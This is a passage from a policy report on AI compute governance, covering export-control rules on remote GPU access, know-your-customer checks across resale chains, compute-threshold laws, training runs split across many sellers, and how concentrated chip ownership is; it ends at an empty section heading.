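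Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's legal position by adding remote access to the activities it may license and penalise. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a Senate version the previous month, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure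 too narrowly. A narrow definition could matter a great deal for resale if it left out companies that sell access to machines they don't operate.

The Cloud Security Act is a weaker measure because its reporting is voluntary. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it to let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. This would help a large provider that already wants to cooperate, but it would do little about a small reseller that doesn't want to look closely at a paying customer.

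Other countries seem to have gone less far. Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2023 to find openings for promoting a KYC scheme. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the developers of very large models, not on the cloud companies that rent to them. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The BIS rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so the strictest duty to identify customers at a data centre in Europe or South-East Asia may come from the US. BIS says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing if a country tolerates evasion.

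### ByteDance and Megaspeed

Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, relays a 19 November Bloomberg report about Nscale, a London-based cloud company planning a $35 billion stock-market listing. Nscale rents Nvidia GPUs in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, through its Singapore unit, Spring. This customer once provided 73% of Nscale's revenue. Nscale has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a US licence to keep renting out the GPUs, and it may not get one.

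A check that stopped at the name on the contract would have found a company in Singapore. Tracing its ownership leads to China, and in this case the link was easy to find. Acting on it would be harder. Few companies would willingly lose a customer that provides most of their revenue, which is a good reason to give an outside regulator a role in the decision.

The second company, Megaspeed, is based in Singapore and supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. US export controls already banned moving the chips there without a licence, while the new rule was meant to restrict renting them out from Malaysia. ABC News gives no figures for the rentals.

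Nscale dealt with a unit of ByteDance, and Megaspeed's business was serving Chinese customers, so neither case depended on an anonymous marketplace. The main weakness was that the law allowed the rentals, which the November rule addresses directly. Resale creates a different problem, because an operator that wants to obey the rule may not know who it is serving.

### A chain with four parties

Suppose an owner outside the United States has 4,000 H100s. A reseller rents 1,000 of them for six months through a marketplace. Two months later, the reseller has more than it needs and sublets 800 for four weeks to a user whose parent company is in China. Those 800 chips total about 12.6 million TPP, just over the limit.

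| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which chips are busy, how much data moves, who pays the bill | The user's name and parent company |
| Marketplace | The reseller's identity, the price and length of the first rental | Any sublet arranged elsewhere |
| Reseller | The user's name, payment details and stated purpose | What the user runs and who owns it, unless it asks |
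| User | Its own owners and its own work | How far its details have travelled up the chain |

The rule covers indirect access and changes of use, so the owner probably needs a licence, but only if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, who the user is. The reseller is in a much better position to find out. It is less clear whether the law treats the reseller as transferring chips that it has never possessed.

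The owner checked the marketplace, the marketplace checked the reseller, and the reseller was supposed to check the user. Only the reseller dealt with the user directly. Adding another reseller would add another check, but there would still be only one company checking the user, and that company tends to have the smallest compliance staff. At $2.74 an hour, the four-week sublet is worth about $1.5 million to the reseller, which would otherwise have to pay for idle chips.

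Small lots make the owner's task harder. Suppose the reseller sublets 100 chips to each of eight Chinese companies instead of 800 to one. No single company comes close to the limit. But the rule seems to add together all the computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies to such companies, so the owner would still exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster lists how this total is calculated among the issues that companies should raise in their comments. If the combined total does count, the owner can comply only by learning about every sublet, however small.

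Short rentals also weaken the check because it can cost more than the sale brings in and take longer than the rental itself. Suppose a proper check costs $500 and takes two days (both figures are invented). That is trivial for a three-month rental of 1,024 H100s, which brings in about $6.1 million. But renting out eight H100s for ten hours brings in $219, less than half the cost of the check, and the two-day wait would last almost five times as long as the rental. Sellers of small, short rentals will either skip the check or do something much quicker, such as confirming that a payment card works.

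Resale also makes monitoring harder. A provider can notice a sudden change in usage by a customer it has served for a year, but it has no history to compare with for a customer who stays a week. If several subtenants share the reseller's account, a sudden change may mean only that one of them has left.

### Passing identity along with the capacity

An exchange or marketplace could solve the timing problem by checking companies before they trade. Members could then rent within minutes, and the cost of the check would be spread over their rentals, so a $500 check would cost $10 per rental for a member that rents 50 times a year. The exchange would have to repeat the check when a member's ownership changes. It would also have to forbid members from subletting to outsiders, or require them to register each outsider first, because the membership check covers only the member and not the customers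 it sublets to.

Standard contracts could extend the check to later buyers. A resale contract might require the seller to pass on the user's legal name and ultimate parent company, forbid further transfers without notice, and let the owner cut off access if the details are false. The owner can enforce the disclosure requirement by issuing each registered user a separate login and activating it only when the details arrive. The owner would then have a record of the user before the computing began, whereas call traceback in the phone network starts after a suspicious call. A contract can't prevent people from secretly sharing accounts, so the owner would still need to monitor usage.

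Resellers may reasonably object that an owner who learns a customer's name could take the customer. A clearing house could deal with this. It stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees payment to both, so it has to know who they are. It could keep the users' names confidential and tell the owner only what the owner needs to comply. In the example with eight subtenants, it would report that companies from the listed countries were using 800 of the owner's H100s. The owner could then apply for a licence or refuse the sublets without seeing the reseller's customer list.

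US futures exchanges already have duties of this kind. According to the CFTC, they must enforce their own rules on access, be able to investigate and punish members, and have a clearing organisation settle their trades. A marketplace for GPU rentals has no such duties unless a regulator extends them or the contract comes under futures law. A clearing house could also check only the trades that pass through it, and most compute is still traded privately. Whether owners used the clearing house's check would probably depend on whether the law allows them to rely on it and who is liable if it is wrong.

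The contract terms seem the most urgent of the three because they don't require a busy exchange. A cloud company could add them to its next reservation agreement. Membership and central clearing become more useful if open trading grows.

### Why checking futures traders reveals little

The CFTC has asked whether compute markets raise greater concerns about money laundering and customer identity than older commodity markets do, and what difficulties brokers would face in running anti-money-laundering programmes for compute futures. These are sensible questions, but they concern who is trading and where their money comes from, so the answers would reveal almost nothing about who is using the chips.

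Suppose a trading firm buys 1,000 of CME Group's planned compute futures. Its broker verifies the firm's identity, owners and source of funds, but the contracts settle in cash, so they give the firm no access to GPUs. An AI developer then rents 1,000 H100s from a neocloud without trading futures. The broker's checks don't identify the developer, which is the one using the chips. Even if the developer did hold futures, its broker's records would show how it had hedged its rent, but not which cluster it was using or what for.

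Checks on futures traders still help investigators find manipulation, but a compute regulator should not count them as part of its own KYC system.

Physical delivery would change this, but only for the few traders who still held contracts at expiry, so the number of companies to check would be manageable. If traders held 10,000 contracts of 730 GPU-hours each at the peak but only 300 at expiry, the exchange would have to arrange access to about 300 chips for a month. It would need to know who was going to use those chips, so it should check identities at delivery rather than at each earlier trade.

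Delivery would also make export law relevant to the contract. Traders on an exchange don't choose each other, so at expiry someone has to match each remaining seller with a buyer. A data centre in Malaysia could be matched with a company it would need a licence to serve. The exchange could restrict delivery to buyers it had approved in advance and pay the others in cash. However, restricting who can receive capacity makes it less fungible, and sellers in different countries might need separate contracts. Delivery would also identify only the first recipient, and if that company resold its hours, the new customer would have to be identified too.

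### Costs to privacy and small providers

Customer checks can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They put the responsible Treasury agency's 2024 budget at $229 million, so nearly all the cost fell on the private sector. They expected a compute scheme to be much cheaper because it would cover only a few very large customers, mostly at well-resourced providers. This was plausible in 2023, but the November rule covers much smaller customers. The rule restricts only companies from certain countries, but an operator can't identify them without checking who owns every customer.

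The harm to privacy depends mainly on which step goes too far. Steps 1 to 3 collect home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers, which a thief could misuse. Usage records are sensitive because a competitor who saw a lab's rentals could guess when it was training its next model. Egan and Heim argue that providers don't need to look at a customer's code or data, and warn of an industry backlash against requirements that significantly reduce privacy. Looking at code or data does seem unnecessary for counting chips and hours. But an exemption that depends on the type of AI model, like the one for recommender systems, pushes operators towards more intrusive checks, so a regulator who cares about privacy should prefer limits based on size.

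Compliance costs small providers a larger share of their revenue. If a compliance officer and screening software cost $200,000 a year, a neocloud that keeps 1,000 H100s rented at $2.74 an hour spends 0.8% of its revenue on them. One with 64 H100s spends 13%, which could easily be its whole profit.

Exempting small firms would be the simplest relief, and it would do little harm if the firm owned 64 chips and resold no capacity. But resellers should not be exempt for being small, because a reseller with few staff and no hardware may still be the only company that knows the user. Letting resellers use a marketplace's checks would cut their costs, provided the marketplace is responsible for mistakes. It would also make small firms more dependent on the marketplaces that can afford a compliance department, and those marketplaces would learn a great deal about who is buying compute.

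## Adding up a training run spread over several sellers

Even a cloud company that checks a customer thoroughly sees only what that customer buys from it. Several laws impose duties on AI developers based on the total compute used in a training run, and a developer can buy that compute from any number of sellers.

### How to count training compute

The size of a run is the number of chips (N) times the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average utilisation (U):

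C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for AI developers. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

A developer can also estimate the total from the design of its model. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A seller rarely knows the number of parameters or tokens, so it has to start from the hardware.

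The Commission expects developers to count the compute for nearly everything that improved the model, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model whose outputs it used for distillation. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A seller's records don't separate these activities, so its total for a customer may be well above the legal total for any one model.

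The Commission also counts every operation equally, however precise the arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so at the same utilisation, a developer using 8-bit arithmetic would reach a threshold in about half the GPU-hours.

### Laws with a compute threshold

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Who has the duties | Status in early December 2026 |
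|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers of general-purpose models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, plus two other conditions | Companies that develop AI or build services on it | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
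| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Developers | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The three state laws reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A startup that splits its purchases may have little to gain by hiding a large run from California, because it would face only the lighter duties.

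South Korea's law covers fewer models than its threshold alone would suggest. A model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in the world met the conditions, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

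None of the five laws requires a compute seller to report a large run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered compute providers as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but it failed. The November export rule puts duties on data centres, but these don't depend on the size of a training run.

Regulators therefore rely on developers to report their own training runs. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of being able to foresee that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the reasoning that large runs take planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. An honest developer can report a run however many sellers it uses. Splitting a purchase matters when a developer doesn't report, or when a regulator wants to check a report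 against someone else's records.

### The same run from twenty sellers

The table assumes H100s running at 40% utilisation and rented at $2.35 an hour, the midpoint for one-year contracts in March 2026. The run in the last column is roughly the size of the one for xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI described in 2025 as the largest to date.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
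|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 7 million | 70 million | 351 million |
| Chips for 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 | 162,000 |
| Rent | $16.5 million | $165 million | $824 million |
| FLOP per seller, with 20 sellers | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips per seller, with 20 sellers | 160 | 1,620 | 8,120 |

If a developer split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among 20 sellers, each seller would see an order for half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American thresholds. A single seller's share exceeds the EU threshold only in the last column.

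Enough chips exist for such a run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 32,500 chips would be 0.16% of that total and about 3.5% of the 920,000 chips that might be on an open market, by the central estimate above.

However, open markets mostly sell small blocks, and even 64 chips were hard to find in the shortage of early 2026. If each of the 77 providers in the *ClusterMAX 3.0* review could fill one 64-chip order, the developer would have 4,928 chips. That is enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 59 days, but 10²⁶ would take more than a year and a half. An order for 1,620 linked chips normally requires a private contract, so a developer ordering that many from each of 20 sellers would have to negotiate 20 contracts.

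A developer could get enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run through one private deal. In December, SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Those chips could finish the run in 58 days, and SpaceX would see the whole order. Buying from one seller is much simpler, so honest developers have little reason to split a run unless no single seller can supply enough chips.

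### Training one model at separate sites

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters at 20 sites, using 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. By the design formula, that much compute is enough to process about 33 trillion tokens. If the developer updates the model after every 60 million tokens, each update can take about 14 seconds.

In ordinary training, each site works on part of the data, and all the sites combine their results before the next step. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving the results over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 1.8 hours per step, so the run would last more than a century.

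A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site take many training steps alone before the sites combine their work. If the sites combined their work every 100 steps and compressed the results to 4 bits per parameter, they would have 23 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange would take about 13 minutes. The sites could keep computing during most of the exchange. In theory, a connection of 5 gigabits per second is therefore fast enough.

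Experiments have tested parts of this at smaller sizes:

| Test | Parameters | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, 2024 | 1.1 billion | 4 groups of machines | Needed 20% more compute to match a single cluster |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Separate groups over the internet | 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of work |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | Ordinary network connections | 357 times more efficient communication |
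| Covenant, 2026 | 72 billion | Over the internet | Results compressed 146-fold |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than ordinary synchronisation |

The 20% figure comes from a comment on *INTELLECT-1 Release*, which also notes that the 10-billion-parameter run had no single-cluster run to compare with. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the INTELLECT-1 timings. The company 0G favours DiLoCoX over Covenant, but concedes that only Covenant produced a model people can download.

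Google DeepMind's test is the closest to a run on rented clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a design for training across distant data centres that needs less bandwidth and copes better with broken hardware. According to 4o4 AI's *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the team deliberately caused failures during training. The system kept training after losing whole groups of machines and added them back when they recovered. A developer renting interruptible capacity would need this ability. But the model had 12 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the size in the example, and the test used four sites, far fewer than 20.

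Adding sites reduces quality as well as speed. Epoch AI reports that training on eight groups of machines instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this penalty kept growing at the same rate, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single cluster. Matching a single-cluster run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 58,000 chips and $295 million. Legal thresholds are based on the number of operations performed, so the extra compute would also push the run further above the threshold.

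The penalty might be smaller. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* found that well-tuned DiLoCo scaled better with model size than ordinary training. Its advantage at larger sizes could offset some of the loss from adding sites, though nobody has published a test near 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company that builds its own network can avoid most of the loss. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, which would take at most 5% longer than a run at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has already tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But a buyer renting spare chips from 20 companies can't lay fibre between those companies' data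 centres.

### Could pooled spare capacity support a frontier run?

Pooled spare capacity probably could not support one of today's largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. The most powerful active network it found in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take three and a half years.

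A run of 10²⁵ FLOP looks much more feasible, since Templar would need about 129 days for it. The compute used in internet training runs has also grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would go from 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2025 to 10²⁵ about now and 10²⁶ in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI thinks the growth could last three to six years but doesn't expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade. A determined group with modest funds could therefore already reach the EU threshold, but for a year or more, only a group that can rent large clusters may be able to reach the American ones.

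Small lots may also have too little memory to hold a large model. In a common setup, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 terabytes for the 500-billion-parameter model. That would fill 100 H100s and leave no working memory, so a 64-chip lot couldn't hold a copy. Pluralis, a startup, has removed this limit by dividing a model's layers among machines in different places, but its models had only about 8 billion parameters.

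The answer would change if marketplaces began to fill orders for a thousand or more linked chips within days. It would also matter if someone successfully trained a model with more than 100 billion parameters across ten or more sites, because developers would no longer have to risk $165 million on an untested method.

Reinforcement learning could change it sooner. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Separate machines can make the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 groups of machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. If frontier training followed this pattern, most of the compute for a reinforcement learning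 run could come from scattered chips, and only the rest would need a large linked cluster.

### What a seller can infer without reading the work

A seller already has the first three numbers in the formula. Suppose it rents 1,620 H100s to one customer for 90 days. It bills for 3.5 million GPU-hours, in which the chips could perform 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. If utilisation was between 25% and 50%, they performed between 3.1 and 6.2 × 10²⁴. If the customer used 8-bit arithmetic, the range doubles, and its upper end passes the EU threshold.

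Other records help to show what kind of work the chips were doing:

| Record | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order and invoice | An upper limit on compute | The chips may have been idle |
| Network between machines | Whether one job could use all the chips | A customer may pay for fast links and barely use them |
| Electricity use | Steady for training, more variable for serving users | Long scientific jobs can be steady too |
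| Data leaving the site | Regular large transfers could mean a split run | Backups also run on a schedule |
| Chip counters | Actual use of the arithmetic units | Many small jobs can add up to the same figure as one large one |

The chip counters are the most useful because they give utilisation directly. None of these records contains the customer's code, data or conversations. Looking at individual queries would be much more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research finding that privacy problems are more serious when regulators monitor a model's use than when they monitor its training.

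It's unclear how accurately sellers could do this, because there seems to be no public test based on bills and electricity use. In the nearest proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), AI companies would do the logging themselves. Each company would record every workload's GPU-hours, chip type, user and purpose, weight the hours by chip, and publish the share that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. A seller would be less accurate because it can't see the purpose of each job.

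Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms, because most large customers are not training frontier models. Suppose 200 customers rent more than 1,000 chips for a quarter, and 10 of them are each doing part of a run above the threshold. A test that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the others would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false. A seller should therefore question a customer who is flagged, but should not cut the customer off because of the alarm.

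Reinforcement learning makes the estimates less accurate. Generating attempts depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so it takes more GPU-hours per FLOP than ordinary training. A seller that assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 10% would overstate the compute fourfold. Generating attempts also looks much like serving users from the outside.

### Combining the sellers' totals

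A hypothetical customer rents from four sellers in one quarter, again at 40% utilisation. A B200's peak speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Seller | Rental | GPU-hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 H100s for 90 days | 17.3 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 6,000 B200s for 60 days | 8.6 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 20,000 H100s for 45 days | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| D | 4,000 B200s for 90 days | 8.6 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
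| **Total** | | **56.2 million** | **1.1 × 10²⁶** |

Each seller supplied less than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they supplied more than 10²⁶. Sellers would have to report chip types as well as hours, because H100s would need 70 million GPU-hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the total here was only 56 million.

The result is too uncertain to prove anything. At 30% utilisation the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold. The customer may also have trained several models, or spent half the time serving users. The sum is a rough upper limit on the training compute the customer could have got from these rented chips, and only the customer can say how much went into one model.

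The least burdensome way to add up a training run's compute is for the developer to list its sellers and for each seller to confirm the hours, but this misses any seller the developer leaves out. Sellers could instead send coded customer names and compute totals to a neutral body, which would decode a name only when that customer's total passed a limit. A government could also run a central register. All three methods depend on sellers tracing a developer's accounts to the same parent company, so they can be no more reliable than the sellers' identity checks.

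Resale can inflate the total or hide part of it. If an owner and a reseller both report the same GPU-hours, the sum includes them twice, so each seller needs to report which hours its customer resold. If the reseller doesn't report, the hours appear under its name instead of the user's. The total also omits chips the developer owns and compute from sellers in countries that don't take part. These gaps are probably larger than any arithmetic error.

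Limits on computing speed avoid most of the need to add up compute across sellers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, three of which would regulate computing clusters by size as well as training runs by total compute. Their cluster limits are 16 H100s, 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (about 100 H100s) and 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000). Each of the 20 sellers in the earlier example would supply 1,620 chips, so each would receive an order above all three limits. But these limits would also cover a great many ordinary customers. A regulator could reasonably use the highest limit to decide which orders sellers should report, and total compute to decide which developers have duties.

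### Are thresholds losing force anyway?

Critics argue that a compute threshold will soon miss dangerous models however developers buy their chips. The best new evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less than that.

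This is a change from what Anthropic expected. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). At $2.35 an hour, $30 million buys about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

California's law may still cover Anthropic, because some of its models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The law requires a report with each new frontier model, but not with a model below the threshold. Most of these Anthropic models are probably above the EU's lower threshold.

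Training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time, partly because algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the requirement would fall to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.7 years at the slow end of that range, or about nine months at the fast end. The 1,620 chips that one seller would supply for a twentieth of the run today could then handle all of it, so the developer would no longer need to split its purchase.

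Developers can also make a model more capable without much new training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is at most 10²⁴ FLOP, or 325 H100s running for 90 days. Ansari says that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may match one trained with 10²⁶ if it uses enough extra compute at inference, and points out that the main threshold rules ignore inference. A developer could rent the inference compute in small lots, because each answer can run on a separate machine.

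The growth of reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because the work is easier to spread across sellers and harder for them to recognise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models have improved almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before, roughly since developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The EU's definition of training compute is broad enough to include this stage, so the threshold still works in principle.

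In defense of thresholds, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold spares smaller, low-risk runs the burden of regulation and, unlike tests of a finished model, can trigger an audit before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that any fixed number will go out of date and says regulators should be able to revise it quickly. The European Commission can already revise the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament, and California's technology department reviews the state's definitions every year.

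*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to run the experiments used to find and test better algorithms, so restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress. This is a reasonable argument for controlling access to chips, but a weaker one for thresholds. The Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of the count, and once somebody publishes a method, others can use it without repeating the experiments.

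In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user thought Anthropic's figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and guessed that matching Anthropic's first Fable 5 model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods. If that is right, the threshold is still roughly right for the strongest models, though perhaps not for long. Other developers would need Anthropic's methods as well as its amount of compute.

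Lawyers and researchers have suggested measures other than compute. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several, including test scores, revenue and numbers of users. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. All of these could be better guides to risk than compute, but a cloud company can't work them out from its own records, so compute is the only measure that a regulator can check with the seller.

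The critics are right that 10²⁶ FLOP won't work for long as the only test of whether a model needs oversight. Ansari argues that thresholds are useful for picking out models to examine but can't be the whole system, and the evidence supports this view better than it supports scrapping them. Even this limited use requires lowering the threshold. At the slow estimate of algorithmic progress, regulators would have to cut it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP within about two years to keep catching models with the same abilities. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, which is much closer to what a buyer can piece together on open markets. As thresholds fall, regulators will depend more on adding up sales from several sellers, even if the market doesn't change.

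## Measuring who controls compute and whether trading spreads it

Supporters of compute trading often say it would help startups and universities compete with the largest technology companies. That depends on how concentrated control of compute is now and which kind of control a trade transfers. A company can control compute by making the chips, owning them, holding a long contract to use them, or influencing their price.

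### Who makes the chips

Chip making is the most concentrated of the four. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC has 72.5% of the world's contract chip manufacturing, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. The research firm TrendForce calculates these shares from the companies' sales, which include chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher.

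Nvidia still dominates chip design, although Google's own chips now make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. China is far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Renting or reselling GPU-hours doesn't directly change who designs or produces the chips.

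### Who owns them

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Ownership therefore became more concentrated while the first GPU marketplaces were opening.

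All five companies are American. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, but China's share is about 11% when measured by the power the chips draw, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, presumably because its chips do less computing per watt. Neither figure is meant to include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would add roughly half a percentage point, and chips rented abroad could add more.

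Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia attributes about half of its data-centre revenue to its four or five largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides this half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia chips. This seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

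These are reasonable estimates, but a difference of one or two percentage points between companies means little. The chips may also not be installed yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors own part of some data centres it attributes to a technology company.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares, as in the earlier example with ten sellers, but with the shares in percent. It ranges from almost zero, for a market with very many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market split evenly between two companies scores 5,000, while one split 90% to 10% scores 8,200.

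The table applies it to chip ownership at the end of 2025, using rounded figures from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
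| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| **Total** | **14.25 million** | **71.25%** | **1,239** |

The other owners add between almost nothing and 139 points, assuming that none of them is larger than Oracle. The HHI is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, roughly what it would be in a market with seven or eight equal owners. The same calculation for contract chip manufacturing gives about 5,350, which means that market is more concentrated than one split equally between two companies.

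The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines define a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and chip ownership is below that threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because the owners keep many of these chips for their own products, and a startup looking for several thousand linked chips has fewer than seven or eight possible suppliers.

### Who has the right to use them

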